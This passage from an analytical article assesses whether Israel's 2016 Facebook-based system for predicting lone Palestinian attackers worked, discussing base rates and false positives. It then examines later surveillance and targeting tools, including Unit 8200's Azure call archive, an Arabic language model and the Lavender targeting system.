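Arrests had also begun to rise before the system existed, so Katz's pattern of more arrests and fewer attacks started without the software. According to Israel Prison Service figures in AURDIP, the number of Palestinian prisoners with no link to an armed organisation grew from 648 to 1,038 in the first months of the violence in 2015.

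Cases like the one near Tapuah Junction cannot explain the fall in attacks either. The Shin Bet counts a person caught on the way with a knife as an attack, as do Berrebi and Weissbrod, so their totals fell because fewer people set out. If the system helped, it did so earlier, when the agency telephoned or arrested people who had not yet picked up a weapon. Whether those people would have attacked is the hardest to know.

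Fisher, in *Israeli Social Media Monitoring Cuts Terror Attacks*, repeats an Israeli claim that attacks by young Palestinians fell by almost 80%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the starting month. On Berrebi and Weissbrod's figures, attacks fell by 65% between October and January, when the system had been running for about two weeks.

Ramati used a t-test to compare the monthly number of attacks before and after the system started. The test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between two averages. He got a probability of 0.16, too high to count as statistically significant, but the monthly totals he prints give about 0.02, which would normally count as significant. Neither result is strong evidence about the system's effect, because the "before" period combines a quiet summer with the October peak, and the test cannot separate the system's effect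 from that of anything else that changed that winter. Most of the Shin Bet's total also has little to do with lone attackers. Of the 601 attacks in October 2015, little more than 60 were stabbings, shootings or car-rammings.

### Other reasons for the fall

Chorev compares the wave to an epidemic, with a sharp outbreak, a decline and a long tail. In his account, Halabi's stabbing in Jerusalem gave others a model, online communities praised those who copied it, and the effect wore off. Berrebi and Weissbrod found some support for this. The number of attacks in one week was among the best predictors of the number in the next, and the risk of another attack was highest the day after an attack, at about 45%. Neighbouring weeks may also be similar because political tensions are the same, so this does not prove imitation. Berrebi and Weissbrod found no clear overall link between attacks and Google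 searches for words such as "intifada", which they used as a rough measure of online interest.

On 2 November 2015, before the monitoring system existed, the Israeli research centre whose bulletins Berrebi and Weissbrod used wrote that the reservoir of young people willing to attack with knives "may not be bottomless" and that the stabbings might dwindle. If each attack inspired others, though, stopping a few early ones would still have made the whole wave shorter.

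Ramati argues that later waves, in July 2017 and October 2022, rose and fell in much the same way even though the system already existed. Berrebi and Weissbrod's figures for July 2017 do not support this. They counted nine attacks that month, compared with six in June and 60 in October 2015, although the 2015 and 2017 waves both began with a dispute over the Al-Aqsa mosque. A supporter of the system could cite this as evidence that it worked. But Berrebi and Weissbrod also mention ten attacks in one week in September 2016, eight months after the system started.

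Some army commanders credit other measures. Ramati cites the arrest of prominent online inciters, closer cooperation with the Palestinian Authority and the withholding of work permits from attackers' families. The Authority's role is difficult to separate from the system's, because many of the people the Authority detained were on lists from the Shin Bet. Such an arrest could prevent an attack only if the detainee would otherwise have carried one out, or if the arrest deterred someone else.

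Extra police patrols probably made some difference in Jerusalem, where Israel also increased arrests. Berrebi and Weissbrod found that, across the whole period, security forces stopped a growing share of attackers in advance and casualties per attack declined. They suggest the forces had gained experience. Seizing guns can explain little of the fall in the number of attacks, because 81% were stabbings and only 7% were shootings. But the seizures could have saved more lives than those shares suggest, since the average shooting killed about twelve times as many people as the average stabbing.

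DB thought that fear played some part in reducing the violence, because Palestinians had learned to be cautious online. If so, the system had an effect, but not necessarily because it predicted anything. Telephoning young men at random might have had the same effect. Fear can also make attackers harder for the agencies to detect, because people who intend to attack can learn to post nothing. The briefing officer complained in 2016 that people changed their ways of communicating every week.

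### How many flagged people would have attacked

Even an accurate system will mostly flag the wrong people if future attackers are rare enough. Suppose that 300 of the 200,000 people monitored would attack within a year, that the system flags 90% of those 300, and that it wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The 200,000 is the retired agents' figure, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
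|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 300 | 199,700 | 200,000 |
| Flagged | 270 | 3,994 | 4,264 |

About 6% of the flagged people are future attackers. The share falls to about 4% at a false positive rate of 3%, the upper end of what Caspi said intelligence organisations would accept. The false positive rate would have to be below about 0.14% for half of the flagged people to be future attackers.

As a wave of attacks subsides, the share of flagged people who would have attacked falls, even if the system is just as accurate. With 100 future attackers (close to the annual rate after April 2016) instead of 300, and a 2% false positive rate, only about 2% of the flagged people would have attacked.

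A rate of 6% may still be useful to an intelligence agency. It is about forty times the base rate in the example, and the system narrows 200,000 people to a number that analysts can examine. In a 2017 article that Ganor summarises, Timme Bisgaard Munk estimated that an algorithm could flag 100,000 innocent people for every terrorist it found, compared with about 15 in the example. Ramati agrees that Israel had unusually good conditions for prediction, with a relatively small population to watch and more than 100 recent attackers to learn from.

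How the agency then uses the list matters most. DB said that if even one of the thousands of people they approached would have attacked and did not, "then it is great". This reasoning is easier to defend if the others received a phone call than if they went to prison. Human review should also have removed some false positives, but nobody has published figures on how well the analysts could tell would-be attackers from other people.

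### What attackers' posts can prove

In its expert opinion, the Shin Bet reported that 70% of attackers' Facebook profiles contained extreme statements. The opinion was meant to show the military court that the agency was looking for the right signs. The Haaretz investigation describes the 70% as a share of all attackers with social media accounts, but the share for that group was only 63%. The figures presumably differ because the agency had left out accounts on other networks.

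Neither percentage shows how dangerous an extreme post is, because the court also needed to know how many people write such posts and never attack. Suppose again that there are 300 future attackers among 200,000 people, and that 70% of the attackers write extreme posts. If 5% of the others also write them, 210 of the more than 10,000 people with extreme posts are future attackers, or about 2%. If 20% of the others do, the share falls to about 0.5%. Extreme posts would be strong evidence only if they were very rare among people who never attack. In the Hamed case, Judge Azmon warned against a "fake correlation" of this kind, and compared the question to the unresolved argument over whether violent computer games make teenagers violent.

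Researchers also disagree about how many attackers gave a warning online. Fisher cites a study in which about 60% had posted messages indicating their intention. Berrebi and Weissbrod found posts related to terrorism for only 62 of the 420 attackers they studied, or 15%. They relied on information that had become public, so they probably missed many.

In their data, security forces stopped 3% of the attackers with known posts before they struck, compared with 26% of the others. One would expect the reverse if Facebook monitoring was leading soldiers to people on their way to an attack. But the authors acknowledge that the comparison is biased. The data exclude people whom the Shin Bet arrested over their posts before they set out to attack. Journalists may also have searched more thoroughly through the pages of attackers who had killed someone or died.

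### Ramati's and Ganor's verdicts

Ramati's main evidence against the system comes from the 104 incitement indictments that he attributes to it. None mentions a weapon, a farewell letter, a witness to a planned attack or a confession to planning one. He finds the lack of such confessions particularly striking, because about 97% of Shin Bet interrogations and 63% of police interrogations of Palestinians in the occupied territories produce confessions of some kind. In earlier research, he found strong signs that some confessions to the Shin Bet were false.

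Ramati considers several innocent explanations. The interrogators may have thought the posts were enough for a conviction, or the people who confessed may have gone into administrative detention, where their files are secret. He doubts the second explanation, because a confession would have made an ordinary prosecution easy. The system may also have found people before they had decided to attack. Elia claimed that 70 Facebook likes were enough for him to tell what was in someone's subconscious. Ramati points out that nobody could disprove such a claim, since it is consistent with a suspect's denial of having a plan.

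But Ramati's result partly reflects how he chose his cases. He had also asked the army for indictments for planning or attempting attacks, but his final sample contains only Facebook incitement cases. Someone caught with a knife after an alert might have faced only a weapons or attempted attack charge, and so been left out of the sample. He also excluded defendants on whom a witness had informed, so we would expect few such witnesses in the remaining files. The girl in the taxi is not in the sample either, because all 104 defendants are male. Prosecutors presented no sign, beyond their posts, that the people jailed for incitement had planned an attack. The indictments are therefore good evidence about that group, but much weaker evidence about everyone the system flagged.

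Ramati nevertheless concludes that the system's recommendations were not much better than a random sample of young men who fit the original profile. He believes the effect on violence would have been much the same if the Shin Bet had approached 2,000 politically active Facebook users at random. He has no data on such a group, so this is a guess. His more cautious statement, that the available data do not clearly support the agency's claims, is easier to accept. BC, the other retired agent, did not know how many of the people flagged would have attacked, but he said the system gave the agency names it "could not reach in any other way".

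Ganor is more favourable. He writes that it is "not hard to argue" that artificial intelligence has succeeded in thwarting terrorism, citing the arrests and warnings of 2016 and 2017. He acknowledges that he relied entirely on what members of the security establishment had said or published, so his article does not independently confirm their figures. He also asks what it means to call 3,300 people "potential" attackers in two years, and suggests that such a high number may mean the filter is too broad. He recommends that courts require incriminating evidence beyond the algorithm's output, and that Israel avoid, as far as possible, using administrative detention for people identified this way.

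The Shin Bet could test part of its claim without releasing anyone or revealing how the software works. It knows who carried out attacks after January 2016 and could publish how many of them the system had already flagged. None of the officials whom Ramati and Ganor quote gives this number. A high proportion would show that the system could recognise attackers, but not how many harmless people it also flagged.

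## Later Israeli surveillance and targeting systems

Since 2016 the Israeli army has acquired larger systems that search Palestinians' communications or rate people as threats. Some reporting traces them to the lone attacks of 2015. The link could be the same officers, the same method of picking people, or the same data or code. The evidence is strong for one officer, Yossi Sariel, and reasonable for the method. There is very little evidence of shared data or code.

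### Yossi Sariel and *The Human-Machine Team*

In 2015 Sariel was an intelligence officer in Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had gone "from funeral to funeral". A subordinate recalled that Sariel's answer was "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel then spent several years running a well-funded project to combine intelligence databases.

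Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, according to the *Yossi Sariel* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Ramati wrongly describes him as already leading the unit when the agencies built the monitoring system, which makes the system look closer to Unit 8200's later projects than it was.

Sariel published *The Human-Machine Team* in 2021. In a passage that the writer Arnon Grunberg quotes on his blog, he argues that a machine can get more out of big data than people can, but cannot understand context and has no ethics. He therefore divides the work between them, and gives lone attackers as one example. People supply cases of past attackers, people and the machine together work out what the attackers had in common, the machine searches for others like them, and people check the results and decide what to do. Like the officer who briefed journalists in 2016, he writes that some attackers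 do not know even the day before that they will attack.

The book applies similar ideas to war, describing a "target machine" that would find enemies through their social connections. Sariel complains of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to a +972 Magazine investigation that Progressive Hub republished. He treats human review as a safeguard in his lone-attacker example, but here partly as a source of delay. The passages show how one influential officer thought about both problems, but they do not show that the army reused software.

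Like Barbing and Elia, former Shin Bet head Nadav Argaman moved to a private company. Ramati reports that Argaman now works for Cognyte Software.

### Text messages and phone calls

The later tool most like the monitoring system is "noisy message", which Unit 8200 developed to rate how dangerous Palestinians' text messages are. Israel National News reports that it scans all Palestinian texts in the West Bank for mentions of weapons or suicidal thoughts, and that it was still active in 2025. In 2016, analysts looked for similar signs on Facebook, and Elia listed text messages among the monitoring system's sources. Noisy message may therefore have begun as part of that system, but no official has said so, and it rates messages, whereas the 2016 software rated people. Nobody has published its error rate or explained what officers do when a message gets a high rating.

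Unit 8200 collected phone calls on a much larger scale. Its own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it defined as suspects. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for giving the unit a separate area on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit's goal, as staff put it, was "a million calls an hour", and from 2022 it used Azure to store the calls of millions of people in the West Bank and Gaza.

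Leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Big Tech and Military*, put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same rate, that would be about 140 million hours, or roughly 25 hours for every Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza.

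The archive was useful even without prediction. Officers could retrieve a person's old calls even if he became a target only later, according to The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers*. In 2016 the agencies used scores to decide whom to examine, but with the archive an officer could choose the person first and look for a reason afterwards. An intelligence officer who had recently served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that the archive was "where they find the excuse" when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason.

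Intelligence sources also said that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*). Several told +972 Magazine that the project had saved Israeli lives, but the sources gave no figures for attacks prevented. One found it reassuring that the system would pick up a person saying he wanted to become a martyr, though such talk is as ambiguous on the phone as it was on Facebook.

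### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that a review had found evidence for parts of the report, including evidence that the Defence Ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. But Microsoft had examined only its own business records, so it could not confirm what was in the stored files.

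On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of the ministry was using, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Unit 8200 had apparently already moved the calls out of the Netherlands, within days of the first report. Military officials said they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the army from moving the work to its many other Azure subscriptions.

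Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the findings unchanged and cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The company promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that the final report does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. The digital rights group EFF cites May reports that Microsoft had fired its general manager there.

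Berger argues that technology companies can restrain surveillance when courts defer to the security services and the services do not restrain themselves. In this case the restraint was weak, because Microsoft could refuse to host the archive but could not make Unit 8200 delete it.

### The Arabic language model

Unit 8200 has also been training a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, on spoken Arabic. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* revealed the project in March 2025. According to one source, the training material contains 100 billion words, some of them from intercepted conversations. Even a call telling someone to come outside is useful for training, because it is an example of how people speak.

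The project's leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a 2024 lecture that the team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". Taken literally, that would include the posts and messages the agencies gathered for the monitoring system. His remark is the closest thing to evidence of shared data, but he did not mention the 2016 system.

The early plans Sayedoff described resemble the earlier monitoring of social media to predict attacks. He said that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, his colleagues imagined AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. OpenAI refused the unit direct access to its model, and existing models could not handle spoken dialects. After October 2023, reservists from technology companies helped the unit develop its own model. It was still in training in the second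 half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun using it.

The model would let officers ask questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. A false answer about a meeting could make an innocent person a suspect.

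The army already uses smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for keywords. Two sources said these models help find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Commanders who don't know Arabic can read the translations and choose people to arrest from growing lists. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said.

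A commander with a monthly target needs enough names to meet it, whether or not those people are dangerous. DB described something similar in 2016, when the monitoring system kept supplying about twenty names no matter how calm the West Bank was. Several sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which requires no trial. The army would not discuss details, but said that professionals use its tools in a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

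### Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. Their sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and been involved in using AI to generate targets. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the software scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and possible targets for strikes.

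The army did not require officers to check why the software had chosen someone, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours.

Common Dreams reports that the officers understood that about 10% of the people marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. If that rate held for the whole list, it would include about 3,700 such people. One officer defended the practice by saying that the army had no time in war to build a case against every suspected junior militant. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home, so that the army could bomb him there.

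Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed how Lavender probably works, using a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. The presentation described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The method, "positive unlabeled learning", starts with people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and members the army has not yet found. The software learns what the suspects have in common and looks for the same characteristics in the unlabelled group.

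The result depends heavily on whom the army puts in the first group. Fortune reports that the examples included civil defence workers. Software that learned from them could rate other civil defence workers highly.

It is uncertain which characteristics Lavender uses. Human Rights Watch looked for clues in Sariel's description of his target machine, where he mentions signs such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Changing phones or addresses would be an especially misleading sign in wartime Gaza, where bombing and evacuation orders forced many civilians to move and people often had to change phones.

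The army denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants and said that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. The general denial is hard to accept because the tool described in the Unit 8200 presentation was meant to find new suspects. The presentation does not prove that the army used the tool as the six officers described, and the claims about human review still rest on their testimony.

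### Lavender and the 2016 system compared

The two systems picked people in a similar order:

| Step | Monitoring system, 2016 | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 149 people the Shin Bet counted as lone attackers | People the army already suspected of belonging to armed groups |
| Population | About 200,000 people, none in Gaza | Residents of Gaza |
| Features | Mainly Facebook activity, with some other data | Many kinds of surveillance data, possibly including contacts and changes of phone |
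| Score | Likelihood of a future attack | Likelihood of belonging to an armed group |
| Cut-off | A fixed score or a fixed number of names; accounts differ | A score set by officers |
| Human check | Analysts removed mistakes and chose a response | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male |
| Consequence | Warning, arrest or no action | Possible airstrike |

Ramati sees the strongest resemblance in how people review the systems' output. He argues that agents like BC, who only had to remove mistakes, carried a lighter moral burden because they no longer had to pick out a young man who had done nothing and decide to act against him. He finds the same effect in Gaza, where one officer said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the job easier. Ramati does not distinguish Lavender from the Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings to bomb, but his argument applies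 to both.

Lavender's task was easier in one respect, because it looked for current members of armed groups, and the army can sometimes check membership against other intelligence. The army can therefore estimate how many people Lavender marked wrongly, but nobody can make the same estimate for the people the Shin Bet warned or jailed in 2016. Members of armed groups were also far more common in Gaza than future lone attackers were in the West Bank, so a smaller share of the people Lavender marked would be mistakes even if the two systems were equally accurate.

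But a mistake in Gaza was far worse. A man the Shin Bet wrongly flagged could answer an agent's questions and the army could release him, while a man the army bombed at home had no chance to correct the mistake, and his family might die with him. An agency might tolerate a 10% error rate for warning calls, but that rate is much harder to justify for airstrikes, particularly with 20 seconds of review.

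No published account shows that Lavender grew out of the monitoring system or identifies any code, model or development team that the two shared. Lavender cannot simply have reused the 2016 list of people, because that list left out Gaza. Many other programs also learn from past cases and rank people by score, so these similarities are weak evidence of a common origin. Sariel's book is better evidence that the same ideas influenced both systems.

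### What October 2023 showed

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Unit 8200 had failed to warn of it, and Sariel resigned in September 2024. In his resignation letter, which Israel Hayom (2024) quotes, he wrote that the unit had collected and distributed detailed information about Hamas's plans. He said this information had not overturned the basic assumptions of the unit or its partners, and that the unit had not discovered when the attack would begin. By his account, more data would not have been enough, because officers had misjudged what they already had.

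Ramati partly blames the Shin Bet's enthusiasm for technology. He cites an investigation by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, in which former officials said Argaman had dismissed recruiting informers as "biblical espionage". One said the technology division had doubled in size, taking posts from the people who ran informers and analysed threats. The officials are unnamed, and after such a failure they had reason to blame a former chief. If they are right, the agency expanded its technology partly by weakening the methods it had used against organisations such as Hamas.

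The 2016 system looked for individuals without organisational ties and did not cover Gaza, whereas thousands of men took part in the October attack under the command of armed groups. The October failure is therefore not evidence that the software could not recognise lone attackers.

Berger quotes the writer Ran Heilbrunn, who argued that Unit 8200 had come to treat speech-to-text programs and Google searches as a substitute for fluent Arabic. Yet after the attack the unit expanded its work on language models, which let commanders choose suspects without knowing Arabic. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls in the cloud also grew, because the army now expected to control the territory for a long time.
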